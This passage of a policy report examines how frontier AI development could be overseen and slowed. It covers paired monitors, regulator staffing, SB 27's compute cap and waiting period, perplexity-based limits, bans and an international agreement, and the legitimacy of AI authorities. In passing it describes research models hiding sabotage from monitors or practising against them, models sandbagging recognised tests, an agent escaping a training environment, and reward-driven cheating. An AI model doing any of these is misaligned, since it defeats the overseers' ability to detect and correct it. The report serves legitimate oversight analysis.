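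Later evidence on whether to use a monitor from a second provider is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same provider, which favours using a monitor from a different one. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and designs differed. Frontier developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, so a monitor from another company may still miss the same errors.

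Both studies used ordinary tasks, such as test questions and résumé screening, and did not examine monitors that look for sabotage. The second provider has a further advantage in sabotage monitoring. A research model trying to hide something may find a closely related monitor easier to predict and coordinate with than an unfamiliar one. This advantage shrinks if the second provider also sells the monitor to the public, because the research model could then practise against it.

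Carro and colleagues' results on panels of AI judges also favour variety, which is a good reason to use a second provider. But the regulator should test the pair together on planted sabotage and choose the second monitor for how rarely both miss it, not for its general ability. Requiring both monitors to approve each action increases false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 2 percent of harmless actions, for unrelated reasons, about 4 percent of harmless actions will meet an objection.

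### Pay, recruitment and access

People still have to choose the monitors, investigate freezes and approve successors. Governments compete with the companies they would oversee to hire these people. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, a generous salary for the civil service. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of an agency where the ordinary federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 that year. Frontier developers advertised research posts at more than $300,000, excluding any company shares.

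Money could ease the American shortage. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That would pay for 200 specialists if each cost $500,000 a year in salary, computing power and support. Congress would still have to appropriate the money and let the center pay salaries above the usual scale.

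Two hundred specialists could do much of this work. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, so a regulator could run five such assessments at once with about 13 people. Freezes require more staff because they can happen at any hour. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each. Three seats at each of five companies would take 63 people before holidays and illness, which is more than the EU's AI Office has for all its work on AI safety.

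The private AI oversight sector is small too. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says the best independent work comes from a few groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The article argues for licensed private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet, and a market for verification would attract money and talent to develop them. On this view, government staff alone would probably not develop the science fast enough.

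The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI and objects that third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks depend on methods nobody has developed yet. It warns that if a law requires audits before those methods exist, auditors may certify whatever they know how to measure. The July FRONTIER Act addresses the shortage of auditing firms, since Congress's own auditors would monitor whether the market had enough capacity. But a count of licensed firms would not show whether any of them could recognise a dangerous research project.

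Recruitment also affects auditors' independence. As demand for evaluators grows, more of them will have received job offers from the companies they examine, as one member of METR's team had. Young auditors may hope for such offers. Temporarily barring auditors from joining companies they have examined would help, but it would make the job less attractive to the people regulators most need.

Access has mostly depended on companies' goodwill. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, under voluntary agreements. METR saw more at Anthropic, but Salvaggio notes that the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency is limited to what companies allow, and asked for mandatory,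 independent audits. If the law placed staff inside a company, they would at least have the right to stay after an unwelcome finding.

### Cost, secrecy and approval by habit

Companies have objected to the expense. The Washington Examiner quotes industry criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data. The direct cost looks bearable for the largest developers. Even a $50 million annual verification contract would be only 1 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A small developer could not afford that, which is a good reason to reserve continuous assessment for the largest developers, as the July FRONTIER Act does.

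Interruptions could burden a company more than fees do. Suppose a company runs 100 AI research projects that together take 10,000 actions a day, and the monitors wrongly freeze one action in 1,000. That produces ten freezes a day. If the panel clears each in two hours, the company loses 20 of its 2,400 daily project-hours, or less than 1 percent. If the panel takes two days, the company loses 480 hours, or 20 percent. A slow panel would therefore put strong pressure on the company to make the monitors less sensitive. Ginns and colleagues limit the delays by letting routine work proceed at full speed, but how much time this saves depends on how quickly people outside the company respond.

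Secrecy is harder to deal with. A monitor from another provider, likely a competitor, would read a developer's most valuable research. Running the monitor on the developer's own computers could keep what it read from its maker, but the maker would then have to give a rival a copy of its model. A site under government control would protect both companies better, but it would hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets and need security to match. Developers might reasonably accept that risk more readily with a public body that has a legal duty of confidentiality than with a competitor.

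Human reviewers may also start approving requests out of habit. If 1 percent of the 10,000 daily actions need a written case, reviewers have to read 100 cases a day. At an hour per case, each can read eight, so the company needs 13 reviewers. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, each reviewer will see a harmful one every 125 working days, or about every six months. After months of approving harmless requests, most people would read the next one less carefully. When research speeds up, giving each case less time is cheaper for the company than hiring more reviewers.

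The regulator could counter this by adding fake cases with known faults. If each reviewer got one a week, about one case in 40 would contain a fault, which would give reviewers a reason to keep looking and show the panel how many faults they catch. A reviewer who misses too many could return to training before a real case arrives. But the fake cases would have to be as subtle as real sabotage, and nobody can be sure what sabotage by a more capable system would look like.

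A company that builds a successor model every three months needs only four approvals a year, so the panel could spend weeks on each. Knowing when to refuse is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Without a standard set in advance, the panel would have to justify any refusal to a company that has already spent heavily on the model. Requiring the company to prove its case for approval would help, and so would agreeing on the grounds for refusal before training begins.

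## Proposals to slow AI development so that overseers can keep up

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards and oversight can keep up. If developers built successor models less often, a panel that needs weeks to judge each one could more easily take that time. If progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, returning to the old rate would halve the change that builds up during every regulatory delay. Without hiring anyone, Illinois would then face 18 months of progress before its first audits instead of 36, measured at the old rate.

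### From an open letter to a proposed stopping point

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Clark in *Import AI 467*, which reprints the text. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not say when to use them.

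Dario Amodei went further in two essays. The first, from September, proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. The second, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

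National leaders were more cautious and did not ask for a slowdown. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents, and raised the possibility of an international institution to convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Nobody signed for the United States or China. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) but wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

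On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. One of OpenAI's agents had earlier escaped a training environment, and in September the company suspended training and testing of its strongest models. OpenAI says the suspension put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and so argues that rules should apply to every developer.

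### A cap on computing power for research

California may be the first place to turn these ideas into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December, with the state's attorney general as a co-sponsor. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main measures, which would start on 1 April 2027. One would limit the share of a developer's computing power used for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The other would make developers wait before using a new model for research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

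The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland and colleagues are not neutral, because they belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. They still list many weaknesses in the bill.

The likely effect of a cap depends on how much research AI does. In the formula that Cotra used for Anthropic, research labour and computing power for experiments count equally. Halving the computing power for experiments would slow algorithmic progress to

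0.5^0.5 ≈ 71 percent

of its former rate. But the cap also covers the computing power that runs AI agents. If agents did all the research and their number fell by half too, progress would drop to 50 percent. A cap therefore slows an automated laboratory more than one where people still do most of the work, which is what an overseer worried about self-improvement would want.

A limit on a share also loses its effect as a company grows. Take a developer that spends 60 percent of its computing power on research and has to cut this to 30. If its total computing power doubles every year, it will have as much for research after one year as it had before the cap, and the amount will keep doubling. In general, cutting the share from s₀ to s₁ buys a delay of

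log(s₀ / s₁) / log(g)

years, where g is the factor by which total computing power grows each year. The state would have to keep lowering the share to slow research any further. From July 2027 SB 27 would let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, so the law could respond.

Developers would measure for themselves what share of their computing goes to research, counting operations by a method of their choice. Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could choose the method and assign its chips so that its research looks as small as possible. For example, a company might own two equally useful groups of chips, one of which performs twice as many operations by the chosen count. If the company runs its research on the other group, research takes up half of its useful capacity but only one third of the reported total. Independent verification would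 begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit the reports in the meantime.

### A waiting period before new models do research

SB 27's second measure would let a developer train and test a new model, offer it to customers and use it for safety work, but not use it for frontier research until a set period after the developer last changed the model's weights. In an earlier list of options, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests nine months. The wait would also delay the point at which a model can sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

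The advantage of a wait is greatest if AI research becomes fully automatic. Imagine that the next generation of models takes six months to build and that each later one takes half as long, because its builders are better. Five generations would take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 11.6 months,

and any number of further generations would fit into the following eleven days. If every new model had to wait nine months before building the next, the same five generations would take almost four years. With Anthropic's wait of 14 days, they would take about 13.5 months. The example exaggerates, since researchers could keep working with older models while they waited, and physical limits would stop the generations from becoming ever shorter. But it shows why the length matters so much. Two weeks is also little time for an outside examination, given that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic.

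An inspector can check compliance with a waiting period without understanding the model, by comparing the date the model was last changed with records of its use. The output floor in banking is appealing for the same reason. Deciding what counts as research is harder. A model that fixes faults in a company's general software may also be speeding up its training code, and Lifland and colleagues find the bill's definition somewhat vague.

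Lifland and colleagues are most worried about an exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Better algorithms keep making small models stronger, so a new model just under the threshold could already outperform older, larger models that had finished their wait. A company could then do its research with a series of small, new models and never wait. It could also buy or copy the results of research done by a startup, which would face neither the cap nor the wait. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

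Even with that change, they think SB 27 might gain about a year at best, and they call this estimate quite optimistic. One member of their group expects an AI system to surpass the best human researchers by May 2027, a month after the measures would begin. If that forecast is right, a nine-month wait would be urgently needed, but the legislature would have very little time to debate it. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB*, but says he would not have a year earlier because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He reports that some OpenAI staff welcome it, though one has doubts about capping a fraction of computing power.

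### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Altman and Brockman would limit capability directly, and they suggested perplexity as a shared measure. It describes how well a language model predicts text. The model reads one word fragment at a time and gives every possible next fragment a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N fragments that actually came next, then

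perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of one half and the next one eighth also has a perplexity of 4, because the two probabilities multiply to 1/16, whose square root is one quarter. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

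OpenAI measures its models' prediction error, or loss, on company code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37 to 47 percent. This small drop in loss accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

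Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts data, "and other measurements", and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

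A self-improving system could not escape a limit on perplexity simply by becoming more efficient, as it could with a limit on computing power, because perplexity falls whether a company uses more computing power or better algorithms. Perplexity also keeps falling after models reach the maximum score on ordinary benchmarks.

However, perplexity describes only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score could have allowed most of the progress made in those years. Scores improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards,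 which supports other evidence that AI progress is accelerating, though the test sample is small.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises OpenAI for publishing its data, adds Anthropic's own loss curve, and describes three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. The comparison below combines figures from The Rupture Brief, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kaplan's article. The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index.

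| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, a developer could train a model to give half of its probability to a meaningless symbol before every word. This halves the probability of each correct word, so perplexity doubles from 4 to 8 and the loss rises by 0.69, three times the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that solved open problems. Anyone who knows to ignore the symbol gets the original model back. An inspector would catch this crude trick, but subtler changes to the training data would be harder to spot. Larsen, Lifland and Westover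 (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also consider perplexity gameable, though less so than a written argument that a model is safe.

The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model learns whatever its training tasks reward, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of training tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

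Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Each developer tests its models on its own code, and models divide text into fragments in different ways. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 fragments and the other into 80, the second model's loss per fragment is 25 percent higher. No outside body does this yet, but one could solve much of the problem by running every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

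Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining and is difficult to compare across developers. He proposed it alongside other measures, so Kaplan's criticism weakens the case for a limit on perplexity alone more than it weakens Pachocki's proposal. Overseers have good reason to look closely at a model when its loss suddenly falls, though a stable loss is poor evidence that capabilities have stopped growing.

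### Other limits on capability and risk

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what an overseer needs to know, but less exact. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. If the law capped progress at 1.5 times its earlier rate, the company and the regulator could each cite an analysis that supported their side. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on it, and its developer would have a reason not to investigate.

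Lifland and colleagues suggest a less demanding use of a capability index. Companies would have to devote at least, say, 70 percent of their computing power to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research. The government would measure capabilities with partly secret tests and adjust the percentages if progress remained too fast. An error in the index would make the percentages somewhat wrong, but officials could correct them, and nobody would have to decide whether a single model had crossed a line.

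They would ideally regulate risk itself, with independent assessors judging how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe. One of their examples is a maximum of 1 percent existential risk a month. That sounds strict, but over a year it adds up to

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11 percent,

which few people would accept from any other industry. Assessors also have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate such a number. Lifland and colleagues accept that the approach relies on subjective judgement and would suffer more than the others under an incompetent or malicious government.

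### Bans on self-improving AI

Banning self-improving models would avoid the need to choose a speed for their development. In September Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and use of frontier models. Auditors inside each company would report directly to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties.

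Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader ban the same month. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The magazine objects that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

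A narrow ban is difficult to write because it must define when self-improvement begins. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August under human supervision. If a ban covered only research done without any people, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee approved everything. A ban on any help from AI would stop engineers from using tools they have relied on for years. A ban would be easier to enforce if it named particular actions, such as letting a model change its successor's training code without review by a qualified person who had time to read the change. Auditors could then look for those actions in the company's records.

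### An agreement between the United States and China

The most far-reaching plan would stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere, while letting people keep the AI applications that are already safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. The institute has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

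The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Several models from 2025 already exceeded the upper threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

Inspectors would enforce this through the chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need

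10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years, to reach the ban. They would need only a week to reach the level that requires approval. Small hidden groups could therefore break the lower limit easily, but a secret project to build a frontier model would need thousands of chips, along with the electricity to run them.

Algorithms are harder to control than chips. If they became three times as efficient each year, a training run of the permitted size could, after two years, achieve what takes nine times as many operations today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They cite controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. But a small group of researchers leaves less evidence than a uranium plant, and the ban might also prevent work that would help with safety.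 Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist.

### Rivals, lost benefits and control of the pace

The usual objection to a national slowdown is that other countries will continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since those companies learn from the answers of American models and would have less advanced technology to steal. This argument is plausible while China is behind, but it weakens as the gap closes, because Chinese companies would then depend more on their own research. A six-month lead would still help overseers, because the United States could use part of it for safety work without falling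 behind, though only once.

A pause in both countries would last longer, but each would worry about secret projects in the other, so the proposed agreement lets each use its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance. Brakel wants governments to invest now in hardware that can prove how someone is using a chip. Verification gets harder each year as more chips spread around the world and better algorithms need fewer of them, so governments have a reason to start counting chips even if they have not decided to slow down.

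Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei, a former biologist, entered the field because he hoped it would lead to treatments for major diseases, and for some patients a year's delay would be too long. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. How much is lost depends on how AI is slowed. Unlike a general ban on training, a cap on research leaves more computing power for customers, so existing models could become cheaper and more widely available while stronger ones took longer to arrive.

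The remaining objection is that whoever sets the pace would hold remarkable power. If the leading companies agreed on limits among themselves, they could choose limits that suited them. SB 27 would give the decision to a state emergency agency, and the international agreement would give it to a council that initially has two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider the present race more dangerous in this respect too.

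The mechanism also affects which companies gain. A cap on capability lets slower companies catch up with the leaders, but a cap on the share of computing power preserves the advantage of whoever owns the most chips, because 30 percent of a large supply is more than 30 percent of a small one. Mowshowitz expects critics to call SB 27 regulatory capture, but replies that its main restrictions would burden only the leading developers. That is a fair point about the burden, but it leaves open whether the cap would keep the same companies in the lead.

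### What overseers would have to do with the time

A slowdown reduces the demand for oversight, at least for a while, but it closes the oversight gap only if reviewers' capacity grows fast enough to keep pace afterwards. Suppose the number of changes that need a check each week grows by 20 every month, and the number that get one grows by 10. The gap then widens by 10 a month. A six-month pause in development, with reviewers still improving at the same rate, would narrow the gap by 60, but it would return to its old size six months after development resumed. If reviewers used the pause to raise the growth in their weekly checks to 20 a month, the gap would stay narrower.

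Working through a backlog of unread logs would therefore help only briefly. Overseers would gain more from measures that outlast the pause, such as trained staff, legal rights of access, automatic checks and chips that can report their use. Some of these take longer to set up than any pause now under discussion. Illinois, for example, needs about 18 months to start its audits, but Lifland and colleagues hope to gain only a year from SB 27. Legislators would have to begin this work before a slowdown, or make the slowdown long enough to finish it.

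A pause would also give researchers a rare chance to test oversight methods on a model that would not soon become obsolete. If the strongest model stayed the same for a year, evaluators could plant sabotage in real research, measure how much of it the monitors missed, improve the monitors and repeat the test.

Lorica, summarising Anthropic's reply, warns that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train models. If they applied six months of improvements as soon as it ended, overseers would face a larger jump than before. Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research would reduce this risk, but they could label almost any research as safety. Lifland and colleagues suggest making them publish all code and results from that share, with few exceptions. Companies would then have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research,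 because competitors could read it.

The pause also needs a condition for ending it. Pachocki wants a concrete milestone in monitoring, which could require monitors to catch an agreed share of planted sabotage by the strongest model available. Independent evaluators would have to run that test, since a developer losing money every day of the pause would have a strong reason to conclude that its monitors had passed. Without such a condition, the pause would probably end when a competitor caught up or investors lost patience, whether or not anyone could yet oversee the next model.

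## Whether oversight institutions keep answering to the public

A regulator with the staff, time and legal power to stop an AI developer could still serve someone other than the public. Elections, courts and a free press normally limit this danger, but only if people can follow what the regulator is doing and have some way to change it. Capable AI could weaken both conditions, even if every AI system does exactly what its operators want.

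### Reasons that citizens can follow

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government share an unstated assumption that the people who govern and the people they govern can roughly follow each other's reasoning. Rost calls this cognitive comparability. The assumption has always held because every ruler so far has been human.

In his account of public reason, the philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify its use with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Suppose a city closes a bridge because an engineer has found a crack. Most residents can't check the calculation, but they know why a cracked bridge is dangerous, and they can ask another engineer. If an AI system closes the bridge for reasons no engineer can follow, nobody can tell whether those reasons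 are good, even if the bridge really is about to fall.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting models might solve the first problem, but not the second. The first problem can also arise when a program is no more capable than the people overseeing it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but did not let it determine the sentence. COMPAS is simple and predicts about as well as untrained volunteers. In comparing present-day arrangements, Rost rates the legitimacy of such programs as strained because the company kept its method secret.

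The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in a person's life. A tenant whose landlord can evict them at any time without giving a reason is not free in this sense, even if the landlord is kind. The tenant will hesitate to complain about the heating. A lease enforced by a court would remove the landlord's unchecked power without changing the landlord's character. By the same standard, an AI authority that treated everyone well would still dominate people if they had no effective way to contest its decisions.

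### Six requirements and a superintelligent authority

Rost adds four requirements to these two and tests each of the six on a human institution. He then applies all six to an imaginary superintelligent authority with a narrow mandate, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. People could override or dissolve this authority, and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job, so bad intentions can't explain its failures.

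| Requirement | What it means | Human example | Superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Judges who consult COMPAS | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | The institution must explain itself and face consequences | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
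| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions effectively | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | National parliaments' objections to EU proposals | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if the institution fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

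Central banks are fairly accountable. Governments give them independence because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy even when this causes inflation later. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but staff economists can help them see whether inflation is near its target. Legislators can also question the head of the bank and choose someone else for the next term. These checks work separately, so a central bank that explains its reasoning badly still has to testify.

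If an authority were superintelligent, the checks on it would fail together. Legislators could still demand explanations and threaten consequences, but they couldn't tell whether an explanation was true or a penalty deserved. If three independent checks each miss a fifth of abuses, all three miss the same abuse less than 1 percent of the time. If they share a single weakness, they could all miss the same fifth. For this reason, Rost may be too hopeful in classifying accountability as a problem that technical progress could solve. He acknowledges that this joint failure is partly structural.

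Rome offers an old precedent for corrigibility. In an emergency, it could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. But Cincinnatus lived among people who could punish him for staying in power. A superintelligent authority would have to accept shutdown willingly, or its designers would have to find a constraint it could not evade. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a constraint for a system that capable.

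The two failures that better design might fix are the growth of the authority's mandate and the wider system's dependence on it. The mandate would tend to grow because each time the authority outperformed a human institution, giving it another task would look sensible. Courts could enforce a narrow mandate, and several AI systems checking one another could prevent one failure from bringing down the whole system. But formal limits need political support. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that an EU proposal on collective action, such as strikes, exceeded the EU's proper role. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among governments, but did not accept the objection.

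Rost thinks institutional design cannot fix the other two failures. A new court or committee would not help people contest decisions that none of its members could evaluate. He concludes that political theorists would need a new account of what justifies power and what it means to contest it.

An obvious objection is that Rost takes his requirements from democratic theory, so an authority that people can't understand was bound to fail them. He replies that human institutions had varied results, so the requirements don't rule out every institution. This reply is only partly convincing, because he tested each requirement on a different institution, and the superintelligent authority fails mainly because he expects its reasoning to be incomprehensible. He thinks it would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow.

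This probably goes too far, because public reason can survive where people can check the result. An AI system might find a better railway timetable by a method nobody understands, and a railway manager could still check that no two trains need the same platform. Rost himself suggests limiting an AI authority to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. That limit would exclude the decisions that matter most for self-improving AI, since by the time anyone can see the outcome of approving a dangerous successor, it may be too late to reverse the approval.

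### Officials who depend on AI advice

Most proposals for overseeing AI leave people in charge and use AI systems as monitors and advisers. Rost's result applies only partly to such institutions. Voters can remove the officials, who think much as other people do, and an AI adviser cannot issue orders. An agency can also switch its adviser off, so correcting it is far easier than correcting a governing authority.

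However, the power to reject advice is of little use to an official who can't tell when to reject it. Rost thinks Wisconsin's distinction between informing a sentence and deciding it works because judges can still form their own view. He expects AI advisers to cause problems with public reason and non-domination long before anyone builds a superintelligent authority.

An agency that must approve every new frontier model might have an AI adviser recommend each decision. If the director followed 99 of 100 recommendations, no one could tell from the record of decisions whether the adviser was excellent or the director had stopped judging. The adviser might also write the published explanations. A capable system can write a clear and reasonable justification for almost any decision, including one it reached on other grounds. Citizens would then receive better explanations than most agencies offer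 today, but would have no way to know whether these were the real reasons.

The agency could protect itself by having officials decide some cases without the adviser. If it handles 100 cases a year, a separate team could decide ten of them and write down its reasons before seeing the adviser's recommendation. The agency would learn how often the team and the adviser disagree, and it would keep some people who can do the work alone, as airlines do by having pilots practise flying by hand. If the team can no longer reach a decision unaided, the agency's right to reject advice is only a formality. Rost's conclusion is therefore a matter of degree for such bodies, which may lose legitimacy well before they lose control.

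### When institutions need people less

Even officials who fully understand the AI they oversee may have less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people both because people can vote and protest and because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. They suspect this need matters more than the formal rights. It is easy to overlook because institutions in every society so far have had it.

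Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on historical evidence. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a substantial cause of the move to democracy two generations later. States that live on oil revenue show the opposite pattern. They can tax their citizens less and use the oil money to keep the army and wealthy families loyal, so they depend less on everyone else.

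AI could cause a similar change in states without oil. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to workers. If a government taxes wages and profits at the same rate, wages supply about 60 percent of that revenue. If AI cut labour's share of output to 20 percent, the owners of AI systems and other capital would supply 80 percent. A government short of money would then worry much more about losing those owners than about losing its workers.

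Other ties between institutions and the public could weaken too. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces under a government's control would probably obey. Officials can use discretion when a harsh rule applies to a sympathetic case, and automating their work could remove that discretion. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, it may become too complex for citizens to use without AI of their own. All of this could happen without an AI system rebelling, since each ministry could adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, and each state could do so because its rivals have.

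The comparison with oil states provides only limited support for the argument. Norway has exported oil for decades and remains a strong democracy. It was democratic before it found oil, and it has continued to tax its citizens heavily. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue, especially if the government still depends on the public. But Norway also still needs human workers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

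The same argument applies to oversight bodies. Some of the warnings before the 737 MAX crashes came from staff at the FAA and Boeing. An agency that replaces most of its inspectors with AI monitors may catch more faults, but it will have fewer people who could refuse an improper order, resign or talk to a journalist. Whistleblower protection laws do little in an agency with hardly any staff. Officials should count this as a drawback of automated oversight even if the monitors work perfectly.

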